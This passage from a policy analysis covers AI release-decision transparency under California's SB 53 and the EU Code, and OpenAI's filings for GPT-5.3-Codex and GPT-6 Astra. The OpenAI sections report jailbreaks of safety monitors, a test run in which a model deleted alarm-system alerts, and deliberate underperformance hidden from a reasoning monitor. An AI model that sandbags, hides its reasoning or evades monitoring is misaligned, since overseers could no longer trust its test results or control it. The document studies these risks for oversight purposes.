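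Industry groups objected to how much detail the bill required. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations compared publishing a developer's security practices to a bank posting the locations of its cameras online. They also warned that a company might feel bound to keep using a safeguard it had described publicly, even after a better one became available. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that published safety protocols could become "a roadmap for bad actors".

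These objections are stronger against descriptions of safeguards than against reasons. An attacker gains little from learning why a company added 8 points to a test score to account for weak elicitation. A list of limitations in a company's tests could help an attacker more, because it might reveal which kinds of misuse nobody had checked for. But the July draft already allowed companies to redact material to protect security or trade secrets, and the Business Software Alliance's letter did not mention the clause on reasons.

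The clause was gone by 5 September, when the Assembly rewrote the bill on the floor. It may have gone a few days earlier. A floor analysis of the 2 September version by the California Legislature (2025) describes the transparency report without mentioning reasons, though a summary of this kind can leave things out. The rewrite also weakened other provisions that would have helped outsiders to check a release:

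| Provision | 8 July draft | July committee amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for deploying the model | Only if deployment would pose a catastrophic risk | For every deployment | None |
| Why the evidence leads to the results | None | Explanation | None |
| Limitations of the assessments | Only if deployment would pose a catastrophic risk | For every deployment | None |
| Whether the model reached a risk threshold | None | Statement, with any actions taken | No separate item |
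| Third-party evaluators | Their results, access and independence, and any constraints on them | Same | Summary of the extent of their involvement |
| Detail in the framework | "Specific detail" | Same, plus the action for each threshold | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Independent audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |

The loss of the audits weakens the indirect duty to justify. An auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its framework and listed any passages too unclear to check. That would have discouraged vague frameworks, which are now the easiest to comply with. The rules on third parties also lost details that readers need to weigh the evidence. A company can now report that two outside organisations tested its model without mentioning that they had three days, or that the company restricted what they could publish.

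In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the main changes lawmakers had made "to address opposition concerns". These included dropping the audits, simplifying the disclosure requirements, adding the good-faith exemption and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list does not name the clause on reasons. The Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups thanked the bill's author for reducing the detail in the frameworks and switching to summaries in transparency reports. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law had become weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. Lobbying is a likely reason the clause was removed, but these records do not show who asked for the removal.

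Lawmakers had little time to consider the new text. In CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair limits testimony to two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill the next day by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 to 8, eight days after the rewrite.

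The final version, from September, added one provision about release decisions. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, a topic missing from the July list. This provision is the first premise of the argument for an indirect duty. Lawmakers thus replaced a duty to publish the reasons for each release with a duty to describe, once, how the company makes such decisions.

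This history counts against reading a full duty to justify into the law. Courts often treat the deletion of a clause from a bill as a sign that lawmakers did not want the law to have that effect. A developer accused of hiding its reasons could point out that the Legislature considered requiring them and decided not to. The narrower argument still holds, because the final text includes the duties to follow the framework and to describe compliance truthfully.

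Some official documents are a poor guide to the final text. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the 5 September version still states that developers must disclose when their models exceed risk thresholds. That was a separate requirement in the July version, but it is not in the final law. One could cite the analysis to argue that the "results" of an assessment include whether the model reached a threshold, which is a sensible reading in any case. But the analysis also reprints an old letter from the sponsors that cites paragraph (c)(3) as the clause on reasons, whereas in the final law that paragraph lets a system card serve as the transparency report.

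### The two regimes side by side

The table compares a full Model Report under the EU Code with a large developer's transparency report under SB 53. Smaller frontier developers in California have to report only the basic facts about the model.

| | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the document | The AI Office; the public gets a summary in some cases | The public |
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods and samples | Summary |
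| Outside evaluators | Available reports, and how the findings influenced the decision | Summary of the extent of their involvement |
| Why the risks are acceptable | Detailed justification, with safety margins | None |
| When the justification would fail | Foreseeable conditions | None |
| How the company decided | Description of the process | General approach in the framework; summary of steps taken for the model |
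| Changes to the framework | Changelog with reasons | Public justification within 30 days, if the change is material |
| Redactions | Only where national security law requires them | Also for trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, with an explanation |

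## How to tell reconstructable reasoning from a formulaic statement

Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 gives readers a way to judge whether a filing explains a release. One standard is whether the filing contains reconstructable reasoning, meaning a record that lets an outsider retrace how the evidence led to the release decision and see where to disagree. A formulaic statement is a claim of safety or compliance that would read the same for a different model with different test results.

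### What reconstructable reasoning is not

A test result is reproducible if someone else can run the same test and get the same score. Reproducing the score confirms the evidence, but not the company's conclusion. In the invented example, an outside laboratory that reran the hacking tasks and also got 38 percent would learn nothing about the 13-point margin that took the model past the 50 percent limit. But a reader who couldn't rerun the tasks because the company keeps them secret could still follow the company's argument if the company set it out.

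Reproducible results are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, the published record lacked at least one basic detail of how the testers had set up or prompted the model. Almost every filing, however well reasoned, would fail a standard that required reproducibility.

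A long filing may also explain little. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on tests of advanced models from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers examined and 1.15 for how they examined it, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for their selection and pay. A company could add fifty benchmark scores to such a report without telling readers how long the testers had.

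Reconstructable reasoning can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose the invented company published its allowances of 8 points for weak elicitation and 5 for later gains, but wrongly added them to 38 to get 49, and released the model without safeguards. The decision would break the company's own rule, but any reader could find the mistake. If the company had added correctly, installed the safeguards and told the public only that the model was safe, its decision might have been sound, but nobody outside the company could have retraced its reasoning.

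*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what organisations should write down when they settle a disputed question, gives a similar example. An invented review system flags a change to a clinical trial's registry entry as significant, under a rule that covers only changes made after patients start to enrol. The record includes the trial's start date, which shows that the trial had not yet begun when the entry was changed. The decision is wrong, but the record is truthful and complete, and a reader can use it to discover the error.

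### The substitution test

A statement is formulaic if it could describe a different model once the name and scores are changed. For example, "Our evaluations found that the model's cyber risk is acceptable with our safeguards in place" could be written about any model.

A statement can include a number and still be formulaic. "The model scored 38 percent on our hacking evaluation, and we consider its risk acceptable" reads just as well with 70 percent, because nothing connects the score to the conclusion. In contrast, "The model scored 38 percent, which our 13-point margin raises above the 50 percent limit, so we added identity checks" would be false with a score of 30 percent, because adding the margin gives 43 percent, which is below the limit. The replacement score should be different enough that it ought to change the decision.

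Some sentences, such as a description of the committee that approves releases, can properly stay the same from model to model. The test is meant for claims that a model is safe or that the company has complied. Even a formulaic claim of this kind does little harm if the filing gives the reasons for it elsewhere.

Formulaic reasons are common even where the law asks for specific ones. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain why they restrict a user's content and submit their explanations to a public database. Brandes examined 25 explanations, one from each of 25 platforms, and counted text as generic if it would suit any similar decision by the same platform. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". In 18 of the explanations, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading this was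 true of 24.

The sample was small, and a language model graded it before Brandes checked the grades. Platforms also make billions of these decisions, whereas an AI company releases few enough models to explain each release properly.

### The reconstruction checklist

The substitution test only identifies empty sentences, so this reference adds a reconstruction checklist of what a full explanation should contain. The checklist is this reference's own, not an official tool, and is based on Measures 4.1 and 7.2 of the Code, which cover a company's criteria for acceptable risk and its reasons for proceeding.

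| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1. What rule did the company apply, and when did it fix the rule? | The limit, and the date the company set it |
| 2. What did the tests find, and with what elicitation? | The scores, and the tools, time and attempts the model had |
| 3. Why do those results imply that level of risk? | A reasoned link from the scores to harm in the real world |
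| 4. What safety margin did the company use? | Its size, and the reasons for it |
| 5. Which safeguards did the company rely on, and how did it test them? | Each safeguard, and the results of attempts to defeat it |
| 6. Who decided, and with what outside advice? | The person or body, the advisers, and what their advice changed |
| 7. What would overturn the conclusion? | Specific events or test results |

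A filing earns one of three marks on each question:

- **shown with evidence**, if it gives a specific answer and supports it with data, documents or details that someone could check;
- **asserted**, if it gives an answer without that support;
- **absent**, if it gives no answer.

An answer counts even if it reflects badly on the company. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to a report that admitted nobody had reviewed its methods and explained why. Similarly, a company that took no outside advice can answer question 6 by saying so and giving its reasons.

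The questions are steps in one argument, so their marks do not add up to a score. A filing with six strong answers and nothing on question 3 would still not show readers how the company got from a test result to a level of risk. The marks also do not measure legal compliance, since a transparency report could satisfy SB 53 with several answers missing.

### Two statements about one model

Suppose the invented company published this statement when it released its model:

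> We tested the model extensively for cyber risk under our safety framework, with help from leading outside experts. It scored 38 percent on our hacking evaluation. After carefully reviewing the results and our layered safeguards, our safety committee concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable.

It could instead have published this one:

> Under the framework we published on 2 March, a model that reaches 50 percent on our 200 hacking tasks may go on sale only with identity checks, and with filters that fail in no more than 1 percent of attempts to get past them. We chose 50 percent because, in our trials, no model below it completed an attack on a simulated company network. In April, this model scored 38 percent when given a web browser, a programming environment and eight hours per task. We added 8 points because our last two models gained 7 and 8 points when outside specialists retested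 them. We added another 5 points for software that customers may connect to the model. The adjusted score was 51 percent, so we installed the checks and filters. An outside firm spent four weeks trying to get past the filters and succeeded in 3 of 400 attempts. Its report is attached. Our safety committee approved the release on 20 May by five votes to one. The dissenting member wanted a longer test. We will reassess if the filters' failure rate rises above 1 percent, or if the adjusted score reaches 70 percent, where our next tier begins.

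| Question | Formulaic statement | Reconstructable statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule and date | Asserted: mentions a framework, but no limit or date | Shown |
| 2. Results and elicitation | Asserted: gives a score, but no test conditions | Shown |
| 3. Link to risk | Absent | Shown for the 50 percent limit, asserted for the 1 percent limit |
| 4. Safety margin | Absent | Shown for the 8 points, asserted for the 5 |
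| 5. Safeguards | Asserted: "layered safeguards" | Shown |
| 6. Decision and advice | Asserted: names a committee and unnamed experts | Shown |
| 7. What would overturn it | Absent | Shown |

Both statements could be true. The formulaic one mentions a framework, a score, outside experts and a committee, so it may look thorough to a hurried reader. But if the score were 70 percent, the rest of the statement could stay the same.

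The reconstructable statement doesn't prove that the release was safe. A critic could object that real company networks are easier to break into than the simulated one, in which case the tier should start below 50 percent. The company never explains why a failure rate of 1 percent is low enough, or where the 5 points come from. Readers can see these weaknesses only because the company set out the rest of its argument.

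### How existing standards compare

Researchers have proposed several standards that go further than the checklist on particular questions. One of them, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The criteria cover details such as the number of test questions, the version of the model, the elicitation methods and the performance of human experts.

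One of their sample texts is a good example of how to answer question 3. It describes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60 percent. The test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60 percent very likely lacks expert skill. A score above 60 percent is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would call for further tests. A reader who saw only the score would not know that a low score is much stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

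Under STREAM, a report should also state whether evaluators disagreed and how long they had to consider the results before the release. It does not have to include a safety margin as such, but it should address how much the model might improve within months. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, because a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes were badly flawed.

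The audit cards that Staufer and colleagues propose are more useful for judging the testers. They record the testers' expertise, their access to the model, who paid them and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. A reader could then tell whether the "leading outside experts" in the formulaic statement were independent specialists or paid consultants who had little time for the work.

Safety cases demand more of the argument itself. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Collecting relevant information or listing good practices the developer has followed is not enough. Nor is showing that a model stayed within the limits of the company's framework, because the developer must also explain why those limits keep the risk acceptable. In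 the paper's sketch, the developer must show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. The invented company's reconstructable statement falls far short of this standard.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks, and that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have written templates for them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries consider them effective. The checklist is less demanding than a safety case, because a company could answer all seven questions in a page without estimating the probability of catastrophe, which nobody yet knows how to calculate reliably.

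Brandes's standard is the closest to the checklist because it concerns the record of a decision rather than a test or a system. A record is sufficient if it is true and a reader can use it to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses, two of which have no direct counterpart in the checklist: what the decision does not establish, and where someone can contest it. For example, a careful filing from the invented company would say that its decision to sell access to its model does not establish that it would be safe to let people download the model and remove the filters.

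### Reasons supplied after the fact

Question 1 is about when the company fixed its rule, because a company that already knows its model's score can choose a limit the model will meet. Ziosi and colleagues write that in standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria while planning, before it analyses the risk. Under STREAM, a company gets full credit only if it states whether it registered in advance which results would change its conclusion, either publicly or with a credible outside body. In one sample text, a company gives the British and American government AI institutes a list of five warning signs before testing begins, and any three of them would move the model to a higher risk tier.

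The company's reasons should also date from before the release. Administrative law, which governs the decisions of public bodies, has long dealt with officials who justify a decision only after someone challenges it. In 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some immigrants who had arrived as children. A new secretary added reasons nine months later, and the Supreme Court rejected most of them as "post hoc rationalization". According to the opinion, excerpted in Teaching Legal History's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), courts judge an agency on "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action". The agency can later explain those grounds more fully, but it must make a new decision if it wants to rely on new ones.

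EU institutions face a similar rule. In a 2000 ruling, available on the legal database BAILII, an EU court held that they must in principle give their reasons together with the decision. If they give none, they can't make up for it by explaining the decision in court. According to *Staff Matters 36* (2026), published by the trade union Union Syndicale, an institution that gave inadequate reasons may, in exceptional cases, add to them during the proceedings.

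AI companies face the same problem that these rules address, though the rules do not bind them. Suppose the invented company released its model in May with the formulaic statement, and explained its 13-point margin only in August, after a newspaper had criticised the release. Even if the explanation were accurate, readers could not tell whether the company had used the margin in May or had worked out in August which figure would make its decision look careful. Brandes makes the same point about any record an organisation writes long after the decision.

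Giving reasons late also lets a decision-maker avoid criticism when it would have the most effect. *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, a law review article, argues that the Supreme Court used its review of the DACA decision to make an administration face the political consequences of its choices. If a company has to state at release that it accepts a 1 percent failure rate, customers and regulators can object before many people depend on the model.

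A company can still revise its reasons, and the Code requires it to update its justification when new evidence appears. The updated reasons are for keeping the model on the market, which is a new decision, so the company should not present them as its reasons for the original release.

### Secrecy and box-ticking

Companies can answer most of the checklist without revealing details that would help attackers. Trade groups raised that risk when they objected to parts of SB 53, and the same objection could be made to asking how a company tested its safeguards. In the reconstructable statement, the company says that an outside firm got past the filters in 3 of 400 attempts, but not how. Where the detail matters, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company leave it out of the public report and give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms the point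 in the report. That confirmation can count as evidence on the checklist if the body specifies what it checked. If the company says only that the details are confidential, its answer still counts as asserted.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled similarly in 2021, in a case about a fund that charges banks contributions based partly on other banks' confidential data. It held that the authority in charge must balance its duty to give reasons against the banks' business secrets, but that protecting those secrets must not deprive the duty of its essence.

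Sometimes the reason for a decision is dangerous to publish. A company might consider a model's biological risk acceptable because the model fails at one particular step in making a weapon. If the company named the step publicly, an attacker would know where to look for other help. The AI Office could still reconstruct the decision from the almost unredacted Model Report it receives, but the public could not.

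Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a company could write a paragraph for each of the seven questions without answering any of them. Brandes's own format for decision records had this weakness. Its automatic check accepted a record that left blank all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions. Its example records came from five areas of work, yet all used identical words to describe how to challenge a decision. Brandes concludes that requiring a field produces an entry but does not ensure that the entry answers the question.

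A reader can mark such entries "asserted" and apply the substitution test to each answer separately. Comparing a company's filings for several models also helps, because a template is easier to recognise when it is repeated. The marks still depend on judgement, and two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer is specific enough. Before finishing their standard, McCaslin and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreement by replacing vague questions with concrete ones and having five people score the same two reports.

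A checklist cannot detect a well-written lie. Brandes rewrote a truthful record so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous. The false version passed every automatic check and contained no sign of the change. Only comparing it with a record that the decision-maker had not written would have exposed the change. For a model release, outside evaluators' reports come closest to such a record, provided the company does not control what they publish.

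## OpenAI's filings for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, each with a long system card. Both releases fall under the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up AI research), and sets two risk tiers for each. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

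OpenAI also promises in its Preparedness Framework to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" for major releases. If that document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February, as critics of the GPT-5.3-Codex release assumed, the law made this promise binding.

### The first High model in cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex writes software and can work through long programming tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states more cautiously that the company has no definitive evidence that the model reaches the High tier, but treats it as High because it cannot rule this out.

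A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI studied past incidents, concluded that severe attacks had required three skills, and chose a test for each. On professional hacking challenges, which test the ability to find and exploit flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model exploits real flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent, up from its predecessor's 87. On Cyber Range, which requires a model to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor passed 8.

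GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three tests. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for High, because the tests leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult, such as defenders who notice an intruder. The card's text does not state the thresholds, but OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. If it fell short on CVE-Bench, the threshold was above its score of 87 percent and no higher than GPT-5.3-Codex's 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, for 102 runs, so those three percentage points amount to about three runs. A reader can't tell whether the new classification depended on that difference.

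To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, acted against suspicious accounts, and required identity checks from people who often used advanced hacking functions. According to the card, testers of the monitor spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (methods that get past a safeguard on many different requests) and found six. In a further 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

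OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable mainly because it expected new jailbreaks to be hard to find and expected to detect people who used them. The institute found one in ten hours, which weakens the first reason, although its staff are more skilled than most attackers. OpenAI published the numbers, so readers can debate its reasoning.

### The disputed clause

For models that are High in cybersecurity, the framework also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI deploys them internally on a large scale. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions. The rule covers internal use because a misaligned model that is good at hacking might get around the systems that confine and monitor it.

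OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so on its reading the model did not need the safeguards.

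The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, claimed that the release broke SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the claim five days after the release. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework.
2. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment when staff make large-scale use of a model that is High in cybersecurity.
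3. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and its staff used the model on a large scale.
4. OpenAI did not have the required safeguards in place.
5. OpenAI therefore broke its framework, and with it SB 53.

The first premise is correct. The third is plausible, since OpenAI describes a "large-scale monitoring system" that covers its staff's use of Codex models, including GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could have objected that it only treated the model as High and never established that it was. But it wrote in the card that this treatment meant "activating the associated safeguards", and that phrase could also matter under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

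On the fourth premise, OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which the company explains why its safeguards are sufficient. The monitoring took place after the fact, so it could not stop a harmful action in progress.

The dispute is therefore mostly about the second premise. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risk, but not in the adjacent column that lists the safeguards. If the risk exists only when a model is autonomous, one could argue that the safeguards against it are needed only then. A separate table of abilities that OpenAI is still studying also mentions a report on misalignment safeguards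 under the heading of long-range autonomy.

Two other features of the framework support the Midas Project's position. The safeguards column contains explicit conditions, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", and autonomy is not among them. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. This suggests that OpenAI should present evidence that a model lacks autonomy in a Safeguards Report, rather than use that claim as a reason to skip the report.

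Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", according to Nolan. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. The critics' reading of the rule is more natural. OpenAI's reading is possible, but someone reading only the framework would be unlikely to arrive at it.

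### The evidence on autonomy

Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, its decision depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for this ability. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks, but the card gives neither the model's score nor the score that would have caused concern. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. The group is a committee of OpenAI leaders that makes recommendations on releases.

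The card also reports conflicting results on autonomy. The model solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges that the security firm Irregular gave it, which require planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. But OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

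One Cyber Range run came close to the danger that the disputed rule addresses. The model set off too many alarms during a simulated attack, and the system stopped it. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. The model had instructions to attack, so the run is evidence of ability and not of bad intentions.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led the field in completing tasks on its own. OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to hacking and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. OpenAI would have struggled to rule out autonomy without a robust test.

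The lack of a test goes back to the 2025 framework, in which OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a "research category" not yet ready for full tracking. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected at the time that autonomy was emerging too quickly for that classification. As OpenAI reads it, the framework made an important safeguard depend on an ability the company could not reliably measure.

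### What came of the complaint

California's Attorney General has not publicly taken a side. The office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty appears to have become public since. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

OpenAI promised in the card to state its intended meaning explicitly in a later version of the framework. It was still preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a reworded rule before it released GPT-6 Astra two weeks later.

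Readers can retrace a release decision only if the rule behind it had one clear meaning before the release. In January 2026, a reader of the framework would probably have expected OpenAI to put misalignment safeguards in place for its first High model in cybersecurity. On 5 February, that reader would have learned that the rule had a condition this model did not meet. OpenAI may well have intended the condition all along, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did or whether it adopted the condition when this release required it.

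OpenAI had time to clarify the rule first. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it wrote that it expected its models to reach High in cybersecurity soon. If it had published the clarification then, critics could have objected that the rule was weak, but they could also have checked whether OpenAI followed it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical tier

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By the time it released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach the Critical tier. One way for a model to qualify as Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help.

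The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) closely matches this definition. OpenAI's experts had the model attack a widely used web browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and it took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One could argue from Irregular's result that OpenAI was too quick to call the model Critical, which would be an error on the side of caution.

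Readers cannot tell from the Astra card whether OpenAI's safeguards met the framework's standard, because the card does not set out that standard. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for such a model, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical tier. The card describes encryption, tighter access controls, monitoring of the model's internal use, and a pause for any work that did not comply.

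OpenAI explains in the card that the framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". This is the reading OpenAI defended in February. Since Astra met both conditions, the disagreement about the earlier wording did not affect the outcome.

### How OpenAI counted refusals

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous questions, which makes the models harder to test. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, the score can understate what an attacker could get from the model by bypassing its refusals. Testers can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, or they can adjust the score for refusals.

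For the High tier in biology, OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer. The resulting scores are upper limits, because the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI compared them with a threshold based on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
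| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment changes the result of one test. The test of practical knowledge has 60 questions, so a score of 63.33 percent means 38 correct answers and 90 percent means 54. The difference is the 16 questions that Astra refused or did not fully answer. It would have needed to get 10 of them right to reach the threshold of 48, or 80 percent. One can also leave out refusals, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did in its own tests of Astra. Doing so here gives 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the threshold.

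With the adjustment, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. Earlier models already had that classification, so the adjustment did not determine what safeguards Astra needed. But readers can redo the calculation using only the card. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI had described the same rule and reported refusal rates, but not the adjusted scores.

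The method works for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because it errs on the side of caution. It works less well for measuring progress, because a model that refuses more often will seem to know more. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in reported scores mostly to safety training. The method also departs from the framework, which calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Astra left 16 questions unanswered, more than a quarter of the test.

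OpenAI used helpful-only versions in several of its tests for the Critical tier in biology. One test measured how well the model could predict which animal cells a coronavirus would enter. The helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42, both below the threshold of 0.75. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests that OpenAI plans to keep using. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, and it used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the newest three.

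### The decline in monitoring

Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other AI models to check this text for signs that the model is deceiving someone or breaking rules. This monitoring works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's reasoning reveals.

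| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions on how to write its reasoning (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys instructions on how to write its reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths it can do without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate errors that a monitor of the reasoning caught, after an instruction to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

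The first two rows concern harmless instructions, such as avoiding certain words, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. OpenAI's figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The third row shows how much the model can do with no written reasoning for a monitor to read. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate its result.

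For the last row, OpenAI told both models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning still caught almost all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

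This affects the capability tests too. Counting refusals as successes corrects for questions that a model openly declines, but not for wrong answers that it gives on purpose. OpenAI did not report that Astra had deliberately given wrong answers without being instructed to. However, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nothing in the test gave it a reason to.

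Some results are more reassuring. When a monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, it caught every attack that OpenAI had told the model to make on a decoy target. Astra also failed to hide its work on maths problems that required long reasoning. OpenAI therefore thinks that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought. But the institute's maths result suggests that models are becoming able to do much harder tasks without one.

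### The reason for releasing Astra anyway

OpenAI gives its reason for deploying Astra in one sentence, which it repeats in the card's section on monitoring. Its tests showed that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, "which make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". In other words, OpenAI can see less of what Astra is thinking but believes it behaves better.

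The main evidence comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks based on the work of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53 percent. Another test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and a decoy that offered a forbidden shortcut. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

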